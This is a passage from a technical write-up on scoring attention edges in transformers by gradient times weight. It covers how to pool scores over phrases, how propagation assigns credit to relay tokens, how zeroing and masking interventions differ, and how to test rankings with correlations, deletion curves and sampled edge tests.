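| "Anna" | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| "who had just…" | 8 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| "and gave the waiter…" | 8 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

The clause about the bank ranks first under the sum, "Anna" ranks first under the mean, and the clause about the waiter ranks first in the last two columns.

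The sum of signed scores estimates the effect of cutting all the span's edges together. The mean estimates the average effect of cutting one of them, so it suits a researcher who can remove a fixed number of tokens and wants the most effect per token. Adding eight tokens with scores of zero to the clause about the bank would leave its sum at 0.40 but halve its mean to 0.025, which would drop it to last place.

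Absolute values also make the sum sensitive to length, because irrelevant tokens rarely score exactly zero. Noise of about 0.005 on each of a hundred tokens adds up to about 0.5. With random signs, the same noise would typically add up to only about 0.05.

Results from related scores show that neither averaging nor summing is safe in general. *AttnLink* (2026) uses plain attention weights to find which database columns a question refers to. Averaging the scores of a column name's tokens worked better than summing them in all three models tested, and the paper suggests that the sum was sensitive to name length. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) found the opposite when tracing a model's behaviour to its training documents. The test included 12-token decoys, about a tenth of the length of the relevant documents. With a log-odds target, two attribution methods scored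 0.05 and 0.18 using the mean, and 0.85 and 0.99 using the sum. Averaging the k highest token scores in each document avoids the length effect, provided that every document has at least k tokens.

Pooling also affects how we read the label-word results. Wang and colleagues compare the mean score of edges from the prompt's text into its label words with the mean score of edges from the label words to the final position. In a 50-token prompt with label words at positions 20 and 40, there are 19 + 39 = 58 edges into the labels and only 2 from the labels to the end. If the mean score were 0.01 for the first group and 0.10 for the second, the totals would be 0.58 and 0.20, so the first group would have the lower mean but the higher total. The paper's description of the flow from label words as dominant in deep layers therefore refers to average edges, not total flows.

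When an answer has several tokens, the scores also need pooling on the reading side. Summing is clearly justified here because the log-probability of a phrase is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), a method for crediting input tokens, uses this joint log-probability as its target and adds up the attributions for each answer token. For gradient-times-weight scores, one backward pass from the joint log-probability gives the sum directly, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients.

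Some methods also normalise each row, dividing the scores of the edges into a position by their total. This keeps the order of the edges within a row but loses the row's importance relative to other rows, so a position whose edges total 0.001 ends up with the same weight as one whose edges total 2. With a causal mask, the first token can only attend to itself, so any positive score on that edge becomes 1. Normalisation can fail for signed scores, because a row with scores of +0.5 and −0.5 would have to be divided by zero, and a negative total reverses every sign in the row. Row normalisation therefore makes sense only for non-negative scores, and only when the total influence into each position doesn't matter.

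### Why an edge is not a word

Even when pooled correctly, a phrase's score applies to its token positions, and by the later layers those positions also hold information from other tokens. An intermediate position that passes on such information is called a relay. In a language model with a causal mask, a relay always comes after its source, so punctuation and formatting near the end of a prompt can carry much of the prompt's content.

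Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, which studies whether a question should come before or after an image. They blocked the edges from the question to the answer position before the softmax in all 36 layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. Every other position could still read the question. When the question came after the image, blocking these edges lowered accuracy on 250 yes/no items from 0.588 to 0.532. Blocking a random span of the same length lowered it by only 0.008.

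The model could still use the question because the tokens between it and the answer, including the closing punctuation and the instruction to answer yes or no, had already attended to it. Abhinandan and colleagues explain that the experiment measures what the direct edges add to the information arriving through those intermediate tokens, not how much the answer depends on the question overall.

The size of the drop is weak evidence for how much the relays carried. If guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, the model started only 0.088 above chance, and its accuracy fell by 0.056. The image is a clearer example, because blocking the answer's direct edges to it left accuracy unchanged when the question came last. The items asked about the image, so any visual information the model used probably reached the answer through later tokens. A ranking of edges into the answer position could correctly score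 the image edges near zero and still lead a reader to conclude, wrongly, that the image was irrelevant.

### Following information through layers

Methods that propagate scores through the layers try to return credit from relays to their sources. Chefer and colleagues begin with a table R in which each token has a score of 1 for itself and 0 for every other token. At each layer they update it:

R ← R + Ā R

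For each source, the second term multiplies how much a position draws from an intermediate position by how much of the source that intermediate position already contains, then sums over all intermediate positions. In a classifier, the row for the position used for the prediction gives a score for every input token.

We can test this rule on the earlier path from "Anna" to "thanked", where a layer 10 head copies the name to "paid" and a layer 20 head copies it from "paid" to "thanked". Suppose this path adds a₁ × a₂ × c = 0.8 to the margin, where a₁ and a₂ are the two attention weights and c is a constant, and no other edge affects the margin. Each edge on the path scores 0.8, because zeroing either one removes the whole contribution. All the credit should go to "Anna", since "paid" only passes on the information. The table shows how the methods divide the credit in a model with 32 heads per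 layer.

| Method | Credit to "Anna" | Credit to "paid" |
|---|---|---|
| Edges into "thanked" only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sum over all edges from each token | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Propagation with head averaging | 0.000625 | 0.025 |
| Propagation with normalised rows | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Using only the edges into the final position, as BiCAM does with its classification token, misses "Anna" entirely. Summing all edges, as *Grad-SAM* does, gives the source and the relay equal credit and counts the same 0.8 twice. Propagation gives "Anna" a score 40 times lower than the relay's, because averaging over 32 heads reduces each edge's score to 0.025 and propagation multiplies two of these scores. Even without averaging, the product would be 0.64 instead of 0.8, which illustrates the objection in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*.

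Normalising the rows changes the proportions. When Chefer and colleagues combine separate text and image streams, they rescale what each token has gathered to sum to 1, which gives it the same weight as the token's own content. They don't do this for a single stack of self-attention layers. In the example, normalising raises "Anna" to the same level as "paid", but this equal split is an assumption and would be the same even if "paid" had contributed everything. *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation* (2023) instead estimates the shares of the attention and the residual connection from gradients multiplied by activations, and scales them to sum to 100%.

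Propagation can also join edges that don't belong to the same path. Suppose "paid" receives both the name "Anna" and information about tense. The name reaches the answer through another token, while the head at "thanked" reads only the tense from "paid". The edges from "Anna" to "paid" and from "paid" to "thanked" both have high scores, so multiplying them credits the path from "Anna" to "thanked", even though no information about Anna travelled along it. Signed scores cause another error, because two harmful edges with scores of −0.4 multiply to +0.16 and appear to support the answer.

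We can avoid these errors for a single relay by splitting its value vector. The residual stream at "paid" is a sum, so if we hold the layer's rescaling fixed, the value vector splits into one part for each term. Taking the dot product of each part with g_i divides the edge's score exactly among the parts. In the example, the whole 0.8 goes to the part that the layer 10 head copied from "Anna". Longer routes need a separate split at every relay, and feed-forward steps mix their inputs so that the score can't be divided exactly in this way.

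Hao and colleagues trace paths across layers without multiplying scores. In each layer below the last, they keep the edges with attributions above 40% of the layer's maximum. They build a tree starting from the token with the largest total attribution from other tokens, then work down through the layers, adding new tokens as they find edges to them. For one film review, the tree showed the words "seldom has a movie so closely" feeding into the position of "has". Each token joins the tree only once, so the tree cannot show that an intermediate token passed on different information at different layers.

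Gradients do solve one problem with propagating plain attention. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) points out that much attention flows into filler, formatting and ideas that the model later abandons. Spreading credit along these dead ends underrates early premises and overrates tokens near the answer that only repeat a conclusion. An edge that leads only to a dead end has a gradient of zero, so its gradient-times-weight score is also zero.

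Gradients don't capture how earlier tokens affect a later one by changing what the model writes in between. Suppose a model adds 3 and 4, writes "7", and then doubles it to get 14. When a researcher runs the finished text through the model and computes gradients for "14", the written "7" is a fixed input. The gradients can still show direct influence from the "3" and the "4", but not that they caused the model to write "7".

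*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) argues that ignoring this step assigns credit to the wrong parts of the prompt. It computes attributions for each generated token and passes them back through earlier generated tokens to the prompt. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) does something similar for models that reason about images, adding direct influence to influence along indirect paths of every length. If "3" has a direct attribution of 0.05 to "14" and 0.4 to "7", and "7" has 0.6 to "14", then "3" receives 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.29, before any discount for longer paths. Multiplication is easier to justify here than between layers, because the attribution for writing "7" is calculated separately and does not already include the later step to "14".

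## Choosing an intervention and a measure of agreement

To test a ranking, a researcher has to choose how to intervene on each edge and how to compare the measured effects with the scores, and both choices can change the result. A score that perfectly predicts the effects of zeroing can put edges in the wrong order for masking, and the same measurements can give a correlation of 0.5 or 1 depending on whether we rank effects by absolute size or signed value.

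### What to do to an edge

| Intervention | What changes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | One weight becomes 0 after the softmax; the others stay the same | How much does this edge contribute? |
| Masking | One score becomes minus infinity before the softmax; the other weights grow | What happens if the head reads from other tokens instead? |
| Replacing the weight | One weight takes its value from another input | Does a difference in attention explain the difference between two outputs? |
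| Blocking a group | All edges between two sets of positions disappear, in every head of several layers | Does information pass directly between these positions at this depth? |
| Deleting the token | The token disappears from the input, with all its edges | Does the output depend on this token by any route? |

Removing an edge by zeroing its attention weight leaves weights that sum to less than 1, so later layers may receive an output of unusual size. Masking the edge avoids this by increasing the other weights, but its effect then mixes the loss of one token's information with a gain in the others'. Zeroing is better for measuring what an edge contributes, and masking is better for testing whether the model makes the same prediction without it.

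Replacing a weight tests something narrower. Suppose the weight on the name falls from 0.67 to 0.60 when "Maria" takes the place of "Anna". The first-order estimate for the replacement is

(A′_ij − A_ij) ∂L/∂A_ij

where A′_ij is the weight on the other input. With a slope of −0.6 this gives 0.042, about a tenth of the 0.40 for zeroing. An edge with the same weight on both inputs gets an estimate of zero, however much the answer depends on it. The replacement also leaves the name itself in place, because the name is in the value vector. The gradient-times-weight score matches this formula only when A′_ij is 0, and then with its sign reversed.

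The choice of intervention can greatly change the result. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports three edits to the start-of-text token in π0.5, a model that controls a robot by planning 50 actions at a time. Setting the token's value vector to zero, with all attention weights unchanged, altered the planned actions by a median of 0.238 in the model's normalised units. Masking the token altered them by 0.036. Swapping in the token's value vector from another scene altered them by at most 0.003, because that vector hardly varies between scenes. In 250 attempts at simulated household tasks, the robot succeeded 107 times without edits, 140 times after zeroing, 116 times after masking and 107 times after the swap. A researcher who tried only the swap would have concluded that the token was irrelevant. These edits covered a whole token in a robot policy, so the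 results don't show how often the interventions give different results for single edges in language models.

### Blocking groups of edges

Masking one edge may have too small an effect to measure if several heads in neighbouring layers carry the same information. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) therefore masked edges in bulk, a method they called attention knockout. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-J prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple", and kept about 1,200 prompts that each model completed correctly. They then masked all the edges from the subject ("Beats Music") to the last position, in every head of 9 consecutive layers of GPT-2 or 5 of GPT-J. Their version of GPT-2 has 25 heads per layer, so each subject token lost 225 edges to the last position.

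Masking the edges from the subject to the last position in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Masking the edges from the other words, which state the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, at earlier layers. Geva and colleagues concluded that the last position receives the relation first and the subject later. The experiment shows where information moves to within a few layers, but it doesn't identify which of the 225 edges carried it.

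Masking edges across a window of layers hides how the effect is divided among layers and heads. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) measured this division in Laya, a small model that chooses between options. Each option has a name, a description and a marker token from which the model computes the option's score. Khan and colleagues moved each name onto another option's description. A fine-tuned version of Laya then followed the name instead of the description on 66.9% of 320 questions. Masking the edges from the names to their markers in layers 14 to 17 cut this to 16.2%. Masking them in a single layer reduced the rate by at most 41.2 points, in layer 16. The largest effect of removing a single head's output was 8.8 points, and the ten most influential heads accounted for only 29% of the summed effect of all heads that favoured the name. A ranking of single edges could therefore be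 accurate and still contain no edge with a large effect.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, blocked even more edges. For prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is", they masked every edge into the last position except those from the first token and the position itself, over a window of layers. They compared this with activation patching, replacing the attention layers' outputs with those from the affirmative prompt and counting how often the preferred answer flipped. Both methods pointed to the middle layers, around layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B. A flip after patching is harder to interpret, because it could come from losing the negation or from adding information from the affirmative prompt. Masking adds nothing from another prompt, although it increases the attention weights on the two positions it leaves open.

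Zhou and colleagues also held the attention weights in all other layers at their original values. An ordinary backward pass includes the effect of an edit on later attention weights, so it estimates the effect of a different intervention. For the scores to be comparable with this kind of intervention, the backward pass has to treat later attention weights as constants.

Deleting a token is the least specific intervention. On a 1,000-token prompt, each token is part of 1,000 edges per head, or about a million in a model with 1,024 heads. Deletion removes all of these edges and the token's residual stream, and shifts the position of every later token. Replacing the token with a neutral one avoids the shift but adds new content.

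### Estimating the effect of masking

The score estimates zeroing. To estimate masking instead, we have to include the growth of the other weights. Take one head and one reading position, so that A_j is the weight on source j, and let G_j = ∂L/∂A_j. As *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) shows in an appendix, masking with minus infinity is the same as setting the weight to zero and dividing the others by the weight that remains:

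A_j → 0, and A_k → A_k / (1 − A_j) for every other k

The masked weight therefore changes by −A_j, and each other weight by A_k A_j / (1 − A_j). We multiply each change by its slope and add:

ΔL ≈ −A_j G_j + A_j / (1 − A_j) · Σ_{k≠j} A_k G_k

Let Ḡ = Σ_k A_k G_k be the average slope, weighted by attention. The sum on the right is then Ḡ − A_j G_j, and the expression simplifies to

ΔL ≈ A_j / (1 − A_j) · (Ḡ − G_j)

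The gradient at the score s_j before the softmax, given earlier, is A_j (G_j − Ḡ) in this notation, so

ΔL ≈ −(∂L/∂s_j) / (1 − A_j)

The formula uses the exact weights after masking and makes a linear approximation only for how the loss depends on those weights. A linear approximation in the score s_j can't give this result, because masking moves the score to minus infinity and the predicted change would be infinite.

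There is a more intuitive way to write it. If Ḡ₋ⱼ is the average slope of the other edges, weighted by attention, then

ΔL ≈ A_j (Ḡ₋ⱼ − G_j)

Masking an edge spreads its attention A_j over the other edges into the same position, so the effect depends on how its slope compares with theirs. If all the edges into a position have the same slope, masking any one of them has no first-order effect, even if they all have large scores.

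Suppose a head has three edges with weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and slopes (−2, −2, 1), and the loss is linear in the weights, so the estimates are exact. The weighted average slope is −1.2 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −1.7.

| Edge | Weight | Slope | Score | Change in loss after zeroing | Change in loss after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −2 | −1.2 | 1.2 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −2 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.13 |
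| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.30 |

Edges 2 and 3 swap places when ranked by size. Masking edge 2 has little effect because six sevenths of its attention moves to edge 1, which is equally helpful. Masking edge 3 moves its attention from a harmful edge to two helpful ones.

The sign of an effect can also depend on the intervention. If edge 2 had a slope of −1, zeroing it would raise the loss by 0.3, but masking it would lower the loss by 0.17, because the edge helps less than the others do on average. Gradient-times-weight scores can therefore disagree with masking results even when the straight-line assumption holds exactly. Researchers should check that the formula matches the intervention before attributing a disagreement to the model's nonlinearity.

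The effects of masking also don't add up. With a straight-line loss, zeroing edges 1 and 2 together raises it by 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8. Masking them separately raises it by 0.45 and 0.13, but masking both leaves all the attention on edge 3 and raises the loss by 2.7. For a set S of edges into the same position, with total weight A_S and total score T_S, the estimate is

ΔL ≈ (A_S Ḡ − T_S) / (1 − A_S)

Estimating the effect of knocking out a whole phrase requires this formula in each head, because the sum of the single-edge masking estimates can be far too small.

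The masking estimates need no further backward pass. With A and G as the matrices of weights and slopes for one head, the code is:

```
row_mean  = (A * G).sum(axis=-1, keepdims=True)
zero_est  = -A * G
mask_est  = A * (row_mean - G) / (1 - A)
```

The last line fails where a weight is exactly 1. Under a causal mask this always happens at the first token, where masking the only edge would leave the softmax with no scores to normalize. To remove an edge, the code must add minus infinity to its score. *Scaling Graph Reasoning* ends its appendix with a formula that instead multiplies scores by a mask of zeros and ones inside the softmax. Read literally, that sets the masked score to 0, and since e⁰ = 1, the edge keeps a nonzero weight. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, "Anna" would keep a weight of 0.21.

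### Controls

A large effect after a knockout could mean that the edges carried something important, or that cutting so many edges in those layers would disrupt any prediction. Khan and colleagues tested this by masking other edges into the same markers, in the same layers. Masking the markers' edges from the question, the text or the other options changed the rate of following the name by at most 5.9 points in any four-layer window, compared with about 51 for the edges from the names. Accuracy on questions with the original names fell only from 90.3% to 90.0%, so the knockout had not damaged the model's general ability to answer. Masking the edges from the descriptions instead raised the rate of following the name, from 75.0% to 90.6% on two sets of questions not used to choose the layers.

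Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, used similar controls on much smaller groups of edges. Their prompts ask, for example, whether a festival should choose a Chinese speaker or a Caucasian American one for a talk on a cultural item such as Feng Shui, with "either" as a third answer. They measured how far the presence of the identity associated with the item moved a model away from "either". They then masked the edges through which that identity's tokens attend to the item, in two or three heads per model. This reduced the shift by 9–23% across eight models. Masking the corresponding edges for the other identity increased the shift by 5–6% in the four instruction-tuned models.

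Floro and Benedetto then drew 100 random sets of heads from the same layers for each instruction-tuned model and repeated the knockout. The average change was within 0.2% of zero, and none of the 400 draws matched the effect of the chosen heads. Using the same layers matters because heads elsewhere in the model might have less influence simply because of their depth. They also scaled the masked contribution up and down instead of only removing it. In most models the shift grew steadily with the scaling, but in Llama-3.1-8B it fell sharply at three times the normal strength.

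A control run must differ from the knockout only in the edges under test. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model still needs the image while it writes an answer. In runs where the question couldn't read the image, they blocked the question's edges in the baseline too, so that the difference in accuracy came only from the answer's edges. When the question could read the image, blocking the answer's edges caused no observed loss for immediate answers but reduced accuracy for answers with step-by-step reasoning. They caution that a zero loss doesn't show that the model didn't use the image, partly because individual answers can change in opposite directions.

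### Measures of agreement

Spearman's ρ is the ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks. Kendall's τ is the fraction of edge pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the fraction they put in opposite orders. In the three-edge example, ranking by size of effect gives the order 1, 2, 3 for zeroing and 1, 3, 2 for masking, so ρ is 0.5 and τ is 0.33. Ranking by signed effect gives the same order for both, so ρ and τ are 1. Readers can therefore learn little from a reported correlation unless they know whether the edges were ranked by size or by signed effect.

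Both correlations count every edge equally, which suits attention edges poorly because most have almost no effect. Suppose 10 edges out of 1,000 matter, and a score ranks those 10 perfectly but orders the other 990 at random. Then ρ is about 0.03 and τ about 0.02, although the ranking is ideal for finding important edges. Another score that ranks all 1,000 edges correctly, except for putting the most important one last, has a ρ of 0.994, even though its ranking is worse for someone who will test only the top of the list.

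The level of aggregation also matters. Khan and colleagues compared attention weights from markers to names, without gradients, with the effect of intervening. They found a ρ of 0.73 across 13 windows of layers but only 0.01 across 448 heads. The windows overlapped, so there were fewer than 13 independent points, and the two comparisons used different interventions, masking for windows and replacing outputs with averages for heads. Even so, the attention weights identified the right layers but did not help in choosing heads. A correlation between layers is therefore poor evidence about edges, and pooling edges from all layers into one correlation can hide the problem. Calculating the correlation separately within each layer and prompt shows whether the score can distinguish neighbouring edges.

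Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring edges that are also among the k edges with the largest measured effects. It covers only the top of the ranking, which is the part people use. When the edges in the example are ranked by absolute effect, the overlap between zeroing and masking is 1 at k = 1 and 0.5 at k = 2. The result depends on k, and an edge that just misses the top k counts the same as one that comes last. If effects near the cut-off are almost equal, small errors can lower the overlap without making the selection meaningfully worse. The sum of the absolute effects of the k chosen edges, divided by the sum of the k largest absolute effects, is a useful second measure.

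The share of decision flips is the proportion of prompts on which the model's top answer changes. It is easy to understand, but it leaves out effects too small to change that answer. Suppose the correct answer leads by 0.4 and the changes in the three-edge table are subtracted from that lead. Zeroing either edge 1 or edge 2 would flip the answer, but masking would flip it only for edge 1. In the experiments with Laya, 21 heads changed the gap between the two competing options by more than one logit on average, but the average gap was 7.5 logits, so most of these changes could not flip the answer on a typical question.

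Flip rates also have to be compared with how often outcomes change without an intervention. When Zheng and colleagues ran the unmodified robot policy twice, 7–11% of attempts had a different outcome, because the hardware's arithmetic is not exactly repeatable and small differences grow over an episode. A flip rate of 8% after an intervention would therefore be indistinguishable from noise in that setup. A single forward pass of a language model is much more stable, but long generated answers can diverge in the same way. Flips in opposite directions also cancel out in overall accuracy. Replacing the value vectors of two of the robot's action tokens lowered success by only 3.6 points overall, while the change on individual tasks ranged from a loss of 18 points to a gain of 14.

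A deletion curve shows the output as a researcher removes edges cumulatively, highest-scoring first. If the output is the probability of the correct answer, a smaller area under the curve means that the ranking placed helpful edges earlier. The order should follow the signed scores, since removing harmful edges early raises the probability. Removing 1% of 512 million edges at a time deletes about five million in the first step, so the curve can't show the effect of removing only the top thousand. Steps of 1, 10, 100 and so on are better, with the area measured on the same logarithmic scale.

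The curve measures the combined effect of removing a growing group, so it can be poor even when the ranking of single components is correct. Khan and colleagues ranked heads by their exact individual effects and then removed them cumulatively. Removing the top ten lowered the rate of following the name from 75.0% to 66.9%, not much below the 73.6% for ten random heads. Removing the top 80 lowered the rate to 29.4%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 90.3% to 41.9%, while removing random sets of 80 left that accuracy at 85.2%. A deletion curve therefore needs a second curve for a task that the removed components should not affect.

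Agreement in sign is the share of edges whose measured effect has the predicted direction. Random guessing gives 50% if the two directions are equally common, but if 90% of edges help, always predicting "helps" is right 90% of the time. Edges with effects below the noise level should be left out, because their signs are arbitrary. The sign is often the most interesting part of a result. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) masked edges from the worked examples in a prompt, five layers at a time. In the case selected for Qwen3-1.7B, the examples worked against the correct answer in early layers and supported it after about layer 13. Absolute values would have shown that both regions were important but not that their effects were opposite.

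None of these measures tests whether the predicted changes are the right size. Doubling every score would leave every measure unchanged, even though the score is meant to predict a change in the loss. A plot of predicted against measured changes, both in nats, would show such errors. Nishat and colleagues instead divided each change by the size of the model's original log-probability, and warned against comparing magnitudes between models. The same fall of 0.2 nats is 200% of a baseline of −0.1 but 20% of a baseline of −1.

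### Testing a sample of edges

Exact tests are sometimes practical. Testing every edge of the earlier 1,000-token prompt would take 59 days at a hundred forward passes a second, but testing the million or so edges into one position would take less than three hours. A full test on one position, or on a short prompt, is a good way to check the score before relying on a sample.

For a larger set, the sample should include edges from every part of the ranking, so that important edges with low scores can show up. The following plan uses 10,000 forward passes, which take under two minutes at the same rate.

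| Rank by size of score | Edges in band | Edges tested | Edges represented by each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,500 | 6 |
| 10,001 to 100,000 | 90,000 | 1,500 | 60 |
| 100,001 to 1 million | 900,000 | 1,500 | 600 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 9 million | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| 10 million to 100 million | 90 million | 1,500 | 60,000 |
| 100 million to 512 million | 412 million | 1,500 | 275,000 |

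The last column gives the weights for estimating how many important edges the ranking missed. Suppose 60 of the top 1,000 edges change the loss by more than 0.05 nats, and so do two of the 1,500 edges tested in the next band, but none of those tested in the other bands. After weighting, the two represent about 12 edges, so the top 1,000 contain an estimated 60 of 72 important edges, or 83%. Correlations meant to describe all edges need the same weights, because high-scoring edges are heavily over-represented in the sample.

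The estimate is much less certain for the lowest band. If none of 1,500 edges tested in a band has a large effect, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.2% of the band's edges do. That limit is at most 18 edges in the second band but more than 800,000 in the lowest. Single-edge tests can therefore show that edges with large effects are rare in the lowest band, but can't rule them out.

Group tests cover this gap. A researcher can zero all the low-scoring edges in one layer, or all those from one paragraph to the final position, and compare the measured effect with the sum of the predictions. If a group has a negligible predicted effect but a large measured one, the researcher can narrow the search by repeatedly splitting it in half and testing each half. If a single edge is responsible, twenty rounds are enough to find it among a million. If the effect fades as the groups get smaller,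 it was spread over many edges or depended on removing several at once. A group can also pass the test because helpful and harmful edges cancel, so it helps to repeat the test with the edges grouped in different ways.

Random edges make a weak control unless they resemble the edges under test. Most edges have weights near zero, so almost any ranking will beat a random draw from all of them. Drawing controls from the same layer, with similar attention weights and distances between tokens, tests whether the gradient adds anything. Ranking the same sample by attention weight alone tests this directly. For claims about heads, the equivalent control is random heads from the same layers, as in Floro and Benedetto's study. With a hundred random draws, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. Edges on one prompt share the same input and loss, so the number of edges tested shouldn't count as the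 sample size in a significance test. Floro and Benedetto had 847 pairs of prompts but based their significance tests on averages for the 66 cultural items.

Researchers should fix the loss, the reading position, the intervention, the value of k and the threshold for a large effect before looking at the results. Five interventions and six measures give 30 possible comparisons, and at least one is likely to look favourable by chance. Khan and colleagues wrote down numerical predictions before each experiment, and 9 of the 12 they could score were wrong. For example, they expected the model to read the names in the first third of its layers but found the effect in the middle. They also chose layers and heads on two sets of questions and tested them on two others, which guards against picking components that happen to suit one set. Edge rankings can be tested in the same way, by settling the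 scoring and pooling rules on some prompts and running the interventions on new ones.

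## Tests of the score against removal of weights and tokens

A gradient-times-weight score estimates how the model's output changes when one attention weight is set to zero, but few published tests remove a single weight. Most delete a whole word or image patch, along with all of its edges. In the older tests on small classifiers, the score did best when the removal was closest to cutting one weight.

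### Erasing weights until the decision flips

In the most direct test, Serrano and Smith (2019) erased attention weights in classifiers that sorted Yahoo Answers questions by topic and IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews by rating. In each classifier, a final attention layer with one head combined words or sentences into a single vector, and a linear layer chose the class. That attention layer had only one reading position, so each of its weights was one edge. Some classifiers also had an earlier attention layer that turned words into sentence vectors, which Serrano and Smith did not change.

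Serrano and Smith removed attention weights in ranked order, highest first, rescaling the rest to sum to 1, until the predicted class changed. A better ranking changes the prediction with fewer removals. They compared a random order with rankings by attention weight, by the gradient of the top class's probability with respect to each weight, and by the product of weight and gradient.

Sixteen of the models had an encoder, a recurrent or convolutional network that mixes information between positions before the attention layer. In 10 of the 16, ranking by the gradient alone flipped the decision with fewer removals than ranking by attention in more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. Ranking by the product of gradient and attention weight often needed slightly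 fewer removals than ranking by the gradient alone, so most of the improvement over plain attention came from the gradient.

The rescaling may have lowered the product's agreement with the intervention. It turns the intervention into masking, whose first-order effect depends on the difference between an edge's slope and the average slope. Any part shared by all the attended vectors adds the same constant to every slope. This constant has no effect under masking, but the product multiplies it by the attention weight, which makes the product's ranking more like that of plain attention.

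Under every ranking, decisions tended to change only after a large share of the weights had been removed. In the recurrent models that attended to sentences, 84–90% of decisions stayed the same both when the largest weight was removed and when, in a separate run, a random one was removed. These models typically had ten or fewer sentences to attend to. For some models and rankings, the median text kept its label until nearly every weight had been removed.

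A late flip doesn't necessarily mean the ranking was bad. Suppose four words have weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and their vectors contribute 5, −1, −1 and −1 to the margin of the predicted class. The margin is the weighted average, 1.4, and removing the first word changes it to −1. If an encoder has mixed the words, the four positions might instead contribute 1.6, 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2. The margin is almost the same, 1.42, but any weighted average of these numbers is positive, so no order of removal can flip the decision while any weight remains.

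Like Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith suspected that the mixing of words in recurrent encoders was the cause, and their other models support this. Removing weights flipped decisions much sooner with convolutional encoders, which mix only neighbouring words, and sooner still without an encoder. In the Amazon model without an encoder, flipping the decision required removing more than half of the weights in only 12.4% of texts with the worst of the four rankings, and in 0.5% with the best. Without an encoder, attention alone ranked words about as well as the gradient or better, and the product of the two was still often the most efficient ranking.

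This evidence comes from single-head additive attention, an older form that scores each position with a small neural network instead of a dot product. Serrano and Smith excluded texts on which the model's decision never changed. They warned that decision flips would be too coarse a measure for language modelling, where almost any removal might change the top answer.

### Deleting words instead of weights

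*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) ranks words by attention, gradient and their product in the same way, but deletes the words from the input. The experiments used five datasets, five encoders and two forms of attention. Each model had a single attention layer on top of its encoder, even when the encoder was BERT, so the tested weights were not those of BERT's own heads.

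With additive attention, deleting the word ranked highest by attention changed the prediction in 8.4% of texts, compared with 8.2% for the gradient and 11.7% for the product of the two. With dot-product attention, which transformers use, the figures were 5.4%, 6.9% and 8.2%.

They also deleted words in ranked order until the prediction changed, and measured the fraction deleted. The table shows this fraction for each encoder, averaged over datasets and forms of attention. Lower values are better. Word omission is another name for leave-one-out. Gradient × input multiplies each word's input vector by its gradient, and integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one.

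| Encoder | Attention | Gradient | Product | Word omission | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word separately | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Convolutional | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| GRU (recurrent) | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| LSTM (recurrent) | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| BERT | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

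The product beat plain attention with every encoder, but it beat all the other methods only when the encoder handled each word separately. In that model, deleting a word only removes its attention weight and rescales the others, so the first row effectively tests masking single edges. With a recurrent encoder, deleting a word also changes the vectors at other positions. Methods that work on the input include this effect, but the gradient with respect to the deleted word's attention weight does not.

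The paper's own comparison is more favourable to the product, which beat word omission, gradient × input and integrated gradients in 40 of 50 cases. However, the paper combined only the product with TaSc, which changes the model by scaling each word's contribution by a learned factor that does not depend on context. In the LSTM models, the simplest version of TaSc lowered the product's fraction from 0.44 to 0.20, but plain attention's only from 0.56 to 0.48. The paper's comparison therefore does not separate the quality of the score from the benefits of changing the model. The table above compares all methods on models without TaSc.

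### Checking the sign

A ranking can identify influential tokens and still be wrong about whether they raise or lower the model's confidence in its prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) checked for this error in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* by removing the token with the largest absolute score from each input. They counted a violation if the score was positive but the model became more confident without the token. They tested nine explanation methods on six tasks. The text models were recurrent and convolutional, and the models for questions about images included two transformers.

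Liu and colleagues removed whole tokens in three ways: deleting the token, setting its attention weights to zero, and replacing it with a blank. They then averaged the three results, which hides any disagreement between them.

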